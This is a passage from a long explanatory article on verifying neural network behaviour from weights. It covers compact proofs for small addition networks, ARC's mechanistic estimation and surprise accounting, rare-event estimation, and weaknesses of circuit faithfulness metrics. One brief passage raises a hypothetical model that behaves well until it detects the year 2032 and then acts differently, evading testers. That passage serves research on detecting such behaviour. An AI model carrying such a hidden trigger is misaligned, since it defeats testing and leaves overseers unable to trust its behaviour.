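where k is again the frequency of the circle, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative values with zero.

Adding up these contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. Each neuron provides one rectangle, with its height given by the formula and its width by the neuron's weights. If there were infinitely many neurons, the rectangles would become the exact area, which is an integral:

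∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ going once around the circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The network has learned to approximate this integral with its limited supply of neurons.

This explanation lets us bound the MLP's error without trying any inputs. In the part of the calculation that does the doubling, the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the curve can't move far from the top of a narrow rectangle. The possible error there depends only on the widths and positions of the rectangles, which anyone can read from the weights, and not on a, b or c, so a single calculation covers every sum. The full bound also includes a small allowance because the output angles are not exactly twice the input angles.

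The most closely studied network used four main frequencies. The table gives errors as a share of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 would be no better than always guessing zero.

| Frequency | Error proved | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | at most 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 18 | at most 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 21 | at most 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 22 | at most 0.48 | 0.03 |

The bounds are better than nothing, but they are 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors. The rectangles are too tall in some places and too short in others, and these errors partly cancel out. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this with little computation, which is the same problem Gross and colleagues had with attention. Their explanation also didn't fit every network they trained, so they calculated bounds only for the 100 networks out of 151 in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched.

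Yip and colleagues also did not prove that any of the networks adds correctly. Their bound applies to the main part of the MLP's output and ignores some smaller terms. Such a proof is hardly necessary for these networks, because Yip and colleagues trained them long enough to get every possible sum right. The work is valuable for its method, because the computation required for the bound grows with the number of neurons and the size of the clock face, not with the number of possible sums.

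The closer analysis also showed that most neurons respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This second response adds to the right answer's lead when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on a circle, where the Pizza method is weakest. As a result, the Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variation in the main network's overall scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86 percent. The standard account of these small networks omitted the second response despite years of research.

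### From explanations to bounds

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) produces bounds on accuracy for networks that learn a wider family of tasks than addition on a clock face. It covers any finite group, which is a set of operations that can be carried out one after another, such as the ways of rearranging five cards. Two rearrangements in a row always amount to a single rearrangement, which the network has to identify.

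The proof comes from a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and a written explanation of them. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and works out the smallest lead each right answer's score has over a wrong answer's. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. Where that difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must also be right. A poor explanation makes the difference large, so few answers can be proved right.

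This would be an attractive approach to ordinary addition, because the ideal method is simple and everybody agrees on the right answers. But it is hard to show that a trained network stays close enough to that method.

### Small transformers that add

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, with layers of attention and MLPs, to do addition with carries. An earlier one-layer network for adding five-digit numbers had reached about 99 percent accuracy but failed when a carry had to pass through many columns, as in 77778 + 22222. They found that two layers with three attention heads each were enough to fix this, and trained more networks of this size to add five-, six- and ten-digit numbers.

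The networks read one digit per token and write the answer from left to right. In 44444 + 55556, the first digit of the answer depends on the units, so the network has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. According to Quirke and colleagues, it sorts each column into one of three cases:

- The digits add up to 10 or more, so the column definitely produces a carry.
- The digits add up to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one.
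- The digits add up to 8 or less, so it can't produce a carry.

The network then combines the cases from right to left. A column whose digits add up to 9 produces a carry if the column to its right does. In 44444 + 55556, the units add up to 10 and all the other columns to 9, so the carry passes all the way to the front and the answer begins with a 1. The network gets each later digit by adding the two digits in that column, adding 1 if a carry comes in, and keeping only the last digit of the total.

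In the abstract, this method gives the exact answer for numbers of any length, and Quirke and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the one taught in school. Unlike the noisy rounding that Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen3-4B, it has no weakness at close carries, because it treats a total of 9 as a separate case and not as a value just below a threshold.

The researchers call a network "known-good" if they understand its algorithm and circuits, have identified and tested all the edge cases, and have measured its accuracy at 99.9999 percent. The edge cases here are mainly long chains of carries. The researchers made these more common in training and wrote test sums by hand to cover them. They judged that their addition networks met the standard.

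In a footnote, Quirke and colleagues define "verified", a word in their paper's title, as meaning that a group of connected neurons reliably and causally contributes to the output in an understandable way, with supporting empirical evidence. The word could easily mislead readers who know it from software engineering, where it usually implies a proof. They gathered their evidence by replacing the outputs of attention heads and MLPs with their averages, checking which digits each head attended to, and looking for activations that fell into three clusters, one for each kind of column. These results support the explanation but don't prove that the network follows the algorithm on every sum.

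The explanation of one important step is also still a conjecture. Quirke and colleagues "posit" that the MLPs combine the three cases into a chain of carries by looking up memorised pairs and triples. A proof would be most useful for this step, because the earlier one-layer network could not do it reliably.

The accuracy figure also leaves room for errors. There are ten billion possible five-digit sums, so a network that is right 99.9999 percent of the time could still get 10,000 of them wrong. Quirke and colleagues explain their standard as at most one mistake in a million attempts. A random test with that result shows only that the error rate is below about five in a million, with 95 percent confidence.

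Testing every case could settle the question for five-digit sums. At a million sums per second, all ten billion would take less than three hours. The same approach would take about three million years for ten-digit sums, so a guarantee would have to come from analyzing the weights. The ten-digit networks would be a natural next target for a compact proof, since they are small and researchers already have a detailed account of their algorithm. A proof would still have to show that the attention heads and MLPs never deviate enough from that algorithm to change a digit.

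Quirke and colleagues also copied a trained addition network into a larger one and trained the result to subtract as well as add. In one combined network, addition relied on 42 of the 48 copied components, but most of the 48 were also used for subtraction. The combined networks got at least 99.999 percent of their sums right. The researchers did not call them known-good, because they did not fully understand the new algorithm. Further training had changed the copied components, so even a proof about the original network would not have applied to the combined one.

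### How far this is from a language model

Compact proofs have not yet been extended to language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which reviews several ways of certifying networks and circuits, reports that these methods still work only on small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about a million times as many weights as a max-of-four network. It also has many more layers across which unexplained errors can build up.

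Human labour is another obstacle. Researchers have so far written the proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing them as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores whether proofs could instead work with the units of a crosscoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as combinations of a few more readable units. Building a formal compact proof this way remains future work. Yip and colleagues also describe their approach as very labour-intensive and think it will need automated tools before it is practical.

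A proof about addition in Llama would also have a narrower scope than its users might expect. It would apply only to one way of asking the question, such as "A + B =", and to numbers up to a certain length. Further training would change the weights and invalidate the proof. If the model wrote out its working first, the proof would have to cover every forward pass, including the ones that chose which digits to copy. Most work that people give to language models has no exact specification, so nobody could state what to prove.

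An assurance case for a language model therefore can't rely on a proof of this kind at present. A case for a very small network with a narrow job could, if a bound well below the true accuracy were good enough. Gross and colleagues think proofs are difficult because the models are poorly understood, and expect bounds to improve as explanations do. But if some errors cancel for no reason that anyone can state briefly, better explanations won't help with those. For that case they suggest relaxing the standard of proof and estimating how the unexplained parts typically combine instead of assuming the worst.

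## How small must a model be before its accuracy can be explained from its weights?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has tried to do what Gross and colleagues suggest and estimate how the unexplained parts of a network typically combine. So far it has succeeded with trained networks of up to about 32 weights. A network of that size is the largest it believes it more or less fully understands in *AlgZoo*, a collection it released in January 2026. ARC has also worked hard on a network with 432 weights, without success. These numbers depend heavily on what ARC accepts as an explanation, which is less than a proof but much more than a plausible story about a few neurons.

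### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs about large networks unworkable, partly because it is so hard to prove that a pattern is absent. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that one digit in ten is a 0, but it is the obvious guess because nobody knows of a reason for zeros to be more or less common. ARC wants to treat networks the same way, by assuming that their parts are unrelated until somebody finds a connection, and then revising the estimate. Researchers making such an estimate can assume that small unexplained errors mostly cancel out, whereas in a proof they have to allow for the worst case.

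Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, tried this on the network that finds the largest of several numbers. He roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of bounding them, and his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. Unlike a valid lower bound, though, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

ARC calls a figure deduced from the weights in this way a mechanistic estimate. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but one of its researchers gives a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network takes 20 ones and zeros as input, so there are about a million possible inputs, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody then tests 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic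 method, by the reasoning in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, should instead estimate 100 divided by a million, or about 0.0001, because the analysis has given no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. If the network does output 1 for every input, ARC believes there is a reason in the weights, and the explanation has to include it.

### Matching a random test

It is easy to produce a bad mechanistic estimate. If a network has to choose among ten positions, anyone can guess that it will be right 10 percent of the time. ARC therefore compares each estimate with what random testing would achieve for the same amount of computation. The average squared error of a test with N random runs is

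V / N,

where V is the variance of a single result. For a network that is right 95.3 percent of the time, V is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, so a test with 1,000 runs is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. An explanation meets ARC's main standard if it leads to an estimate that is at least this accurate and takes no more computation than the 1,000 runs. Any single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many similar networks.

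ARC conjectures that such an explanation always exists, and calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC proposes that every type of network has a mechanistic estimation method that does at least as well as sampling when given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. It also can't simply be the answer, because the method has to use it for questions drawn at random from a large family.

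The argument for the principle is that choosing what to check should never work worse than checking at random. For example, a network might read 100 ones and zeros and output a 1 for 49 percent of inputs, when a crude analysis predicts 50 percent. Random sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if only the first ten digits affect the output, a method given that explanation can run all 1,024 combinations of those digits and get the exact percentage.

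Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it isn't yet a fully mathematical statement because "mechanistic" has no exact definition.

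### Counting surprises

ARC's second measure, surprise accounting, is stricter. It asks how much of a network's success still looks like luck once the explanation is known, and counts the luck in bits. One bit is the surprise of calling a coin toss correctly. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term grows whenever the explanation relies on a fact about the weights that could have been different. The second term measures how unlikely the network's behaviour remains given only the explanation.

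ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE counts as 1 bit, like a correctly called coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Including this fact takes 1 bit but reduces each TRUE to about 0.415 bits, so the total falls to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit also always computes the opposite of the top half, which takes another 22 yes-or-no facts about the gates to establish. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the OR gate must output TRUE. The outputs then add no bits, and the total is 23.

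ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation, also in bits, that went into selecting the network. ARC had drawn the top half of its circuit at random and then fixed the same 23 details to make the output always TRUE, so there was no reason to look for a better explanation. A list of answers is enough if the network has memorised them and no explanation has a lower total, so this measure doesn't require an elegant mechanism.

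### Ten weights

The networks in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on those whose task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and carry a few values, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

The smallest of the three that ARC describes has ten weights. It reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a version of it by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. If the hidden state is (p, q) and the next number is x, the new hidden state is

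p′ = ReLU(−p + q + x)

q′ = ReLU(p − q − x),

where ReLU again replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, the score for position 0, the first in the list, is p − q, and the score for position 1 is q − p.

With the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden state starts at (0, 0). Reading the 3 gives 3 and −3, and ReLU turns these into (3, 0). Reading the 5 gives −3 + 5 = 2 and 3 − 5 = −2, so the hidden state becomes (2, 0). The scores are then 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses position 0, where the 3 is.

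This always works. After the first step, p − q equals the first number. After the second, p is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't, and q is the same with the numbers swapped. The smaller number therefore gets the higher score.

The trained network's weights have the same signs, once the hidden values are put on a suitable scale, but their sizes are less tidy, and the network gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC worked out this rate from the weights. If we plot each pair as a point on a plane, with the first number x₀ across and the second number x₁ up, the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is

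a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions around the centre. In four of these regions, whichever of a₀ and a₁ is larger is the one that guarantees a right answer. The other two regions contain the line where x₀ = x₁, and there the network is perfect only if a₀ and a₁ are exactly equal. They are equal to within about one part in 2,048.

The border between the network's two answers is therefore tilted slightly away from that line, by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the centre. ARC draws the numbers from a bell curve, which makes every direction on the plane equally likely. The error rate is thus the share of a full circle that lies between the border and the line:

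(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas a random test would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. It also shows that the network can go wrong only if the two numbers are within about 0.05 percent of each other.

The explanation uses 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, which account for 14 bits. Specifying which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions adds another 4. In the other two regions a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal, which is much more surprising and adds about 22 bits, for a total of about 40. ARC says that this total "plausibly" matches the amount of optimisation in training, because training probably had to make those values nearly equal. ARC didn't calculate that amount independently, so its claim to full understanding depends partly on judgement.

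### From 32 weights to 432

ARC explained the ten-weight network by checking its regions one by one. This method quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's parts to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that this analysis counts as full understanding, but it was good enough for ARC to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

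The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC found that five of the neurons compute recognisable quantities, at least approximately. One holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. The other three each hold the largest number so far minus the latest number, although for two of them the largest is taken with one earlier number left out.

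After the list 2, 7, 4, for example, the first of these neurons would hold 7 and the second would hold 0. A neuron that subtracts the latest number from the overall maximum would hold 7 − 4 = 3, and one that does the same but leaves out the 7 would hold 4 − 4 = 0. These values help with this task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second largest.

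ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 percent of the time, but could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. The descriptions of the trained network's first five neurons are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the approximation errors affect the final answer. Most of the other 11 are connected to one another too densely to describe separately. ARC therefore knows what some of the neurons do but can't derive the trained network's 95.3 percent accuracy from that.

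An explanation has to beat sampling, which takes very little computation here. Running this network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do 1,000 runs, or fewer than three million multiplications, in a fraction of a second. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough, and has asked other researchers to try.

At least two readers took up the challenge. One described four of the neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in those neurons' activations, but it didn't cover most of the network. Another, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that switching off almost any of them badly damaged accuracy. When he set every input except the two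 largest to zero, the network was always right, so its errors seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers.

Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large number arrives, which reduces the network to ordinary matrix multiplication and makes it much easier to analyse. But the formula he posted in February 2026 has terms for only two input numbers. The network makes no errors when the other inputs are zero, so the formula can't by itself predict an error rate of 4.7 percent. He wasn't sure that he had "exactly followed the brief".

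Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. When ARC announced a new contest in mid-2026, it wrote that good methods for estimating the behaviour of trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". In another 2026 post, an ARC researcher giving his personal view wrote that ARC still does not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

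### Large networks that have learned nothing

ARC has had much more success with untrained networks. In May 2026 Wu and colleagues published a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights. One of their main examples is a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. It has about 330,000 weights, roughly 760 times as many as the network that ARC could not explain. So the number of weights matters less than whether training has arranged them in ways that someone has to discover.

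Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any particular input. For a single neuron this is simple. Suppose that it multiplies two independent inputs, both from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, by 3 and 4, adds the results and applies ReLU. The sum has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. A standard formula then gives the neuron's average output as

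5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

A test with 100 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.3.

In a whole network, neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their outputs are related, and after ReLU these outputs no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore track summary numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders describe departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness. At each layer, the method uses the weights to calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and drops those above a chosen order K. The first-order cumulants at the last layer are the estimate.

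Dropping the higher orders adds little error in a wide network, where each neuron sums many small, nearly unrelated contributions. In a network of width n and fixed depth, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. To achieve this, Wu and colleagues had to give special treatment to terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without it, widening the network didn't reduce the error. They proved that their best version is n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor, for small enough errors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of their experiments used ReLU.

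With two hidden layers of width 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With four layers they usually did 10 to 100 times better, and in some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight layers, the most detailed version (K = 4) did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run, because nobody has optimised the software for speed.

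### Estimating rare events

The results on rare events, which random tests tend to miss, are more relevant to reliability. Wu and colleagues tested whether their method could estimate how often one of a network's final values exceeds a high threshold better than random tests could. They gave it about as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

An event with a probability of about 1.8 in a million would not occur in 99 out of 100 tests of that size, so those tests would estimate its probability as zero. The cumulant method's typical error at such probabilities was less than 30 percent. It outperformed the alternatives tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

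Understanding how an event comes about can save even more work. *Competing with sampling* describes a failure that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10^-18, so a tester would need about 10^18 runs to see it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions are independent, because if they tended to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

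An estimate like this for an adding model might reveal that it fails on 14 random sums in a million because of runs of nines, before anyone had thought of testing them. But random networks can't add, and the cumulant method works because their weights have no particular pattern. Training makes some of the higher-order departures from a bell curve important, so researchers would need to identify which ones to keep. ARC hopes to do this by following the network throughout training and updating the explanation at each step. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

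Results from trained networks are less encouraging. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes how he and a colleague studied small language models with one to four layers. They chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and tried to estimate those probabilities using about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Their best method that used the models' internals split each recorded list of activations into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, so that a thousand runs yielded a million artificial cases. This did better than simple random sampling but worse than importance sampling, in which the tester chooses inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that choice.

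Well-designed sampling is hard to beat on deep networks, even random ones. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have been running a contest to estimate the average outputs of such networks, with entries open until 17 October (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). The first phase used networks with 32 layers. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a contestant reports that sampling with inputs chosen to balance one another scored 23 times better than a method that tracks means and covariances through the layers. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling, using a fixed set of inputs chosen without looking at the network.

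The second phase uses networks that are wider and half as deep, where knowledge of the weights should help more. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that a blend of three parts weight-based estimate and one part sampling did better than either alone. For now, the best estimate for a deep network seems to involve running it, although these results are contestants' own reports and better mechanistic methods may exist.

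### Is the standard too strict?

A lot of knowledge that seems useful falls short of ARC's standard for an explanation. ARC's researchers know what five neurons in the 432-weight network do, and they used that knowledge to design a more accurate network, but by their own standard they have not explained the original. Tim Coe found the worst known case of the Pentium bug by reconstructing the divider, and his reconstruction would not have needed to predict the overall error rate to do this. Similarly, Huang and colleagues flagged doubtful answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct using only a partial account of its mechanism.

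ARC adopted the standard partly because researchers have never agreed on what counts as an explanation, so any interesting finding can pass for progress. Hilton prefers to define an explanation by what it lets someone estimate. ARC's earlier standard relied on bits of surprise, but he found it hard to say why anyone should need an explanation that met it. A more accurate estimate is plainly useful, and anyone can check whether a method produces one.

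ARC also worries about what an incomplete explanation leaves out. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers might fail to simulate 2032 convincingly, and an explanation that covered 95 percent of the model's behaviour could easily miss the part that checks the date. The same applies to an ordinary fault in addition that affects only a few sums in a million.

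The third reason is that language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who claims to understand a language model completely should be able to explain a 432-weight network that does only that. ARC thinks that researchers who aim for complete understanding have spent too much effort on partial accounts of enormous models and too little on complete accounts of slightly complicated ones. This is a good argument against claims of complete understanding, but it doesn't show that partial understanding is useless, which is what the "ambitious" and "pragmatic" camps in interpretability disagree about.

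The standard seems right for some claims and too strict for others. If someone says a model's mechanism shows that it is 99.9 percent accurate, it is fair to ask whether the mechanism predicts that figure as well as a simple test would. But overall accuracy on random inputs is what sampling measures best, and few people need an explanation to measure it. A tester would find an account that was five percentage points off on overall accuracy, but correctly predicted which sums the model would get wrong, more useful than an exact average. ARC partly accepts this, and notes that even partial success at estimating rare events could have practical benefits.

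An explanation could also meet ARC's standard without anyone understanding the network. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be formal objects that an algorithm would use to produce estimates. They might be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". The lack of understanding may not matter to a user who only wants to know how often a model fails.

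That user would still need a reason to trust the estimate, which could be wrong if the network contained a pattern that nobody had noticed. Researchers can check an estimator against random tests when failures are common enough to count. If the network fails only once in a billion cases, though, checking the estimator for most tasks would require the testing it was supposed to replace. Addition would be a good first task to try, because testers can produce rare kinds of sums on purpose. They could use an estimator to predict how often one of Quirke and colleagues' small addition networks fails on sums with a long run of nines, and then run a few million such sums to check the prediction.

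## How far can an explanation of a model be trusted?

Anyone can check an explanation of one of ARC's small networks by comparing the error rate it implies with the error rate measured in a test. Most published explanations of language models don't imply an error rate. Researchers instead judge them by their faithfulness, meaning how closely they match what the network computes. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so anyone who cites a circuit as a reason to rely on a model also needs evidence that the circuit is faithful.

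Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by overwriting everything outside it and checking how much of the behaviour survives. They take the lead of the right answer's score over a wrong one's and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit's lead − baseline lead) / (full model's lead − baseline lead),

where the baseline is the lead that remains when they overwrite the circuit as well. Suppose that the full model favours 72 over 62 by 5 points, the circuit alone favours 72 by 4 points, and the baseline is 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.8, or 80 percent. The 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues report for their arithmetic circuits is a score of this general kind.

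### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores depend heavily on how researchers do the overwriting. They retested the most studied circuit in any language model, which GPT-2 supposedly uses to complete sentences about John and Mary with the right name. Sun and Toneva compared models on the same task. The circuit's discoverers had replaced the components outside it with their average activations and reported a faithfulness of 87 percent. Overwriting individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, as did overwriting at every position in the sentence instead of selected ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 percent, and others gave scores below zero, which means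 that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

Even the order of the calculation affects the result. Suppose the full model's leads on two sentences are 10 and 1, and the circuit's are 5 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 73 percent, but averaging the two sentences' percentages, 50 and 300, gives 175 percent. An average can also hide a poor match on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found many sentences on which the circuit did not behave like the model.

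More careful measurement would not remove the problem, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network built from a known program, so its mechanism was not in doubt. One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when it is overwritten with activations from another input, since nothing changes, but essential when it is overwritten with zeros, which destroys the information. Similarly, replacing activations with their averages over many sums preserves whatever is common to all sums, so an addition circuit found this way could omit the part of the model that detects that the task is addition.

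The faithfulness score can rank circuits wrongly, which limits its use even as a rough guide. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and checked which one better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on which of four automatic search methods produced the circuits.

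The choice of ablation again made a large difference. In one task, a model has to complete a year so that it falls after a given one. If the given year is 1741, for example, the last two digits must be above 41. Geng and colleagues made small and large changes to a published circuit for this task and compared the circuits in pairs. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 percent of pairs when they replaced activations with those from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when they replaced them with zeros. In the pairs ranked wrongly with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate.

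They suspect that overwriting the rest of the model puts the circuit's own components in conditions that never occur in the intact model, and that some circuits happen to work better under those conditions. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, the score switched to favoring the better circuit in 96 of 100 cases, though they had picked these cases from the most persistent errors. Their measure of which circuit is better isn't neutral either, since it also runs each circuit with the rest of the model overwritten.

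### Many explanations that fit

More than one explanation could get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is also the last binary digit of the inputs' sum, so it is about the smallest possible addition problem. A network could solve it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

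The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that, on their own, gave the right answer every time. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in an average of about 536 consistent ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They chose an algorithm and searched for neurons that might carry out its steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing those neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They tested two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So even a complete set of causal experiments could not establish which of the two the network uses.

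These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because circuits that differ by only one connection count as different. A task with four possible inputs also rules out very few explanations, and networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

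Something similar happens with addition in a real language model. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, each containing 5 percent of the model's connections. They found one circuit from sums of two numbers and another from sums of three. The two circuits share only about half their connections, yet both scored 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three, so we can't determine from these scores which connections the model uses to add.

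Published explanations have also contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two studies that examined the same model on the same task and gave apparently valid accounts of different mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. That is reasonable for inputs on which all the explanations agree, such as the four inputs to "exclusive or". But explanations that have fit equally well so far might disagree on untested inputs, so it matters to anyone who uses an explanation as a reason to trust the model's answers there.

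### Explanations that fail on other inputs

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found using some of a task's questions also works on others. In one task, a model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what a given box contains. They found one circuit in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first item in the list. It scored 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. A circuit found using questions about the eighth item scored 0.93 on them.

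One study compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. Some of the failures may have occurred because the model itself is worse at a variant, which can also lower a circuit's score.

Addition did relatively well. No pair of addition variants failed in both directions, and circuits that the researchers found on sums written as "10 + 50 =" also worked on sums in words. But the researchers used only numbers and answers that fit in a single token, so these results are no evidence about the long sums that models often get wrong.

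A circuit can also combine several mechanisms without any sign of this in its score. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mix of addition and box questions. It scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the circuits found on each task alone. But the two tasks use different mechanisms, because the circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes. If a model used a separate method for a few unusual sums, a circuit averaged over thousands of ordinary sums might contain little of that method and still score very well.

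*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues for a more hopeful view. If researchers could show that a model applies one algorithm to an open-ended range of inputs, they would have some reason to expect it to handle new inputs the same way. The paper also warns that the tools used to search for an algorithm's steps can overfit, and may find a step that exists only for the inputs used in the search.

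### Information that the model doesn't use

Experiments have also confirmed that probes can detect information the model barely uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that uses the activations of Gemma 2 9B to classify statements as true or false. The researchers used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into more readable units. They ranked these units by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing units that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of units that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random units flipped 1 percent.

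The same thing can happen with sums. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model gave a wrong one. The probes don't seem to have simply learned to add, because other probes could read the two numbers almost perfectly from early layers, and a probe that did its own adding should have been able to produce the answer there too. The paper concludes that the model probably holds partial, noisy information about the right answer and fails to make full use of it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), which isn't about arithmetic, a probe of the last layer identified the right answer in 73.9 percent of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one.

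### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Some researchers have responded to these problems by asking for proof. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) worry that a circuit may match its network on every test image but differ on an image almost identical to one of them. They use a verifier, the type of program that can prove local robustness, to check a whole region of inputs at once.

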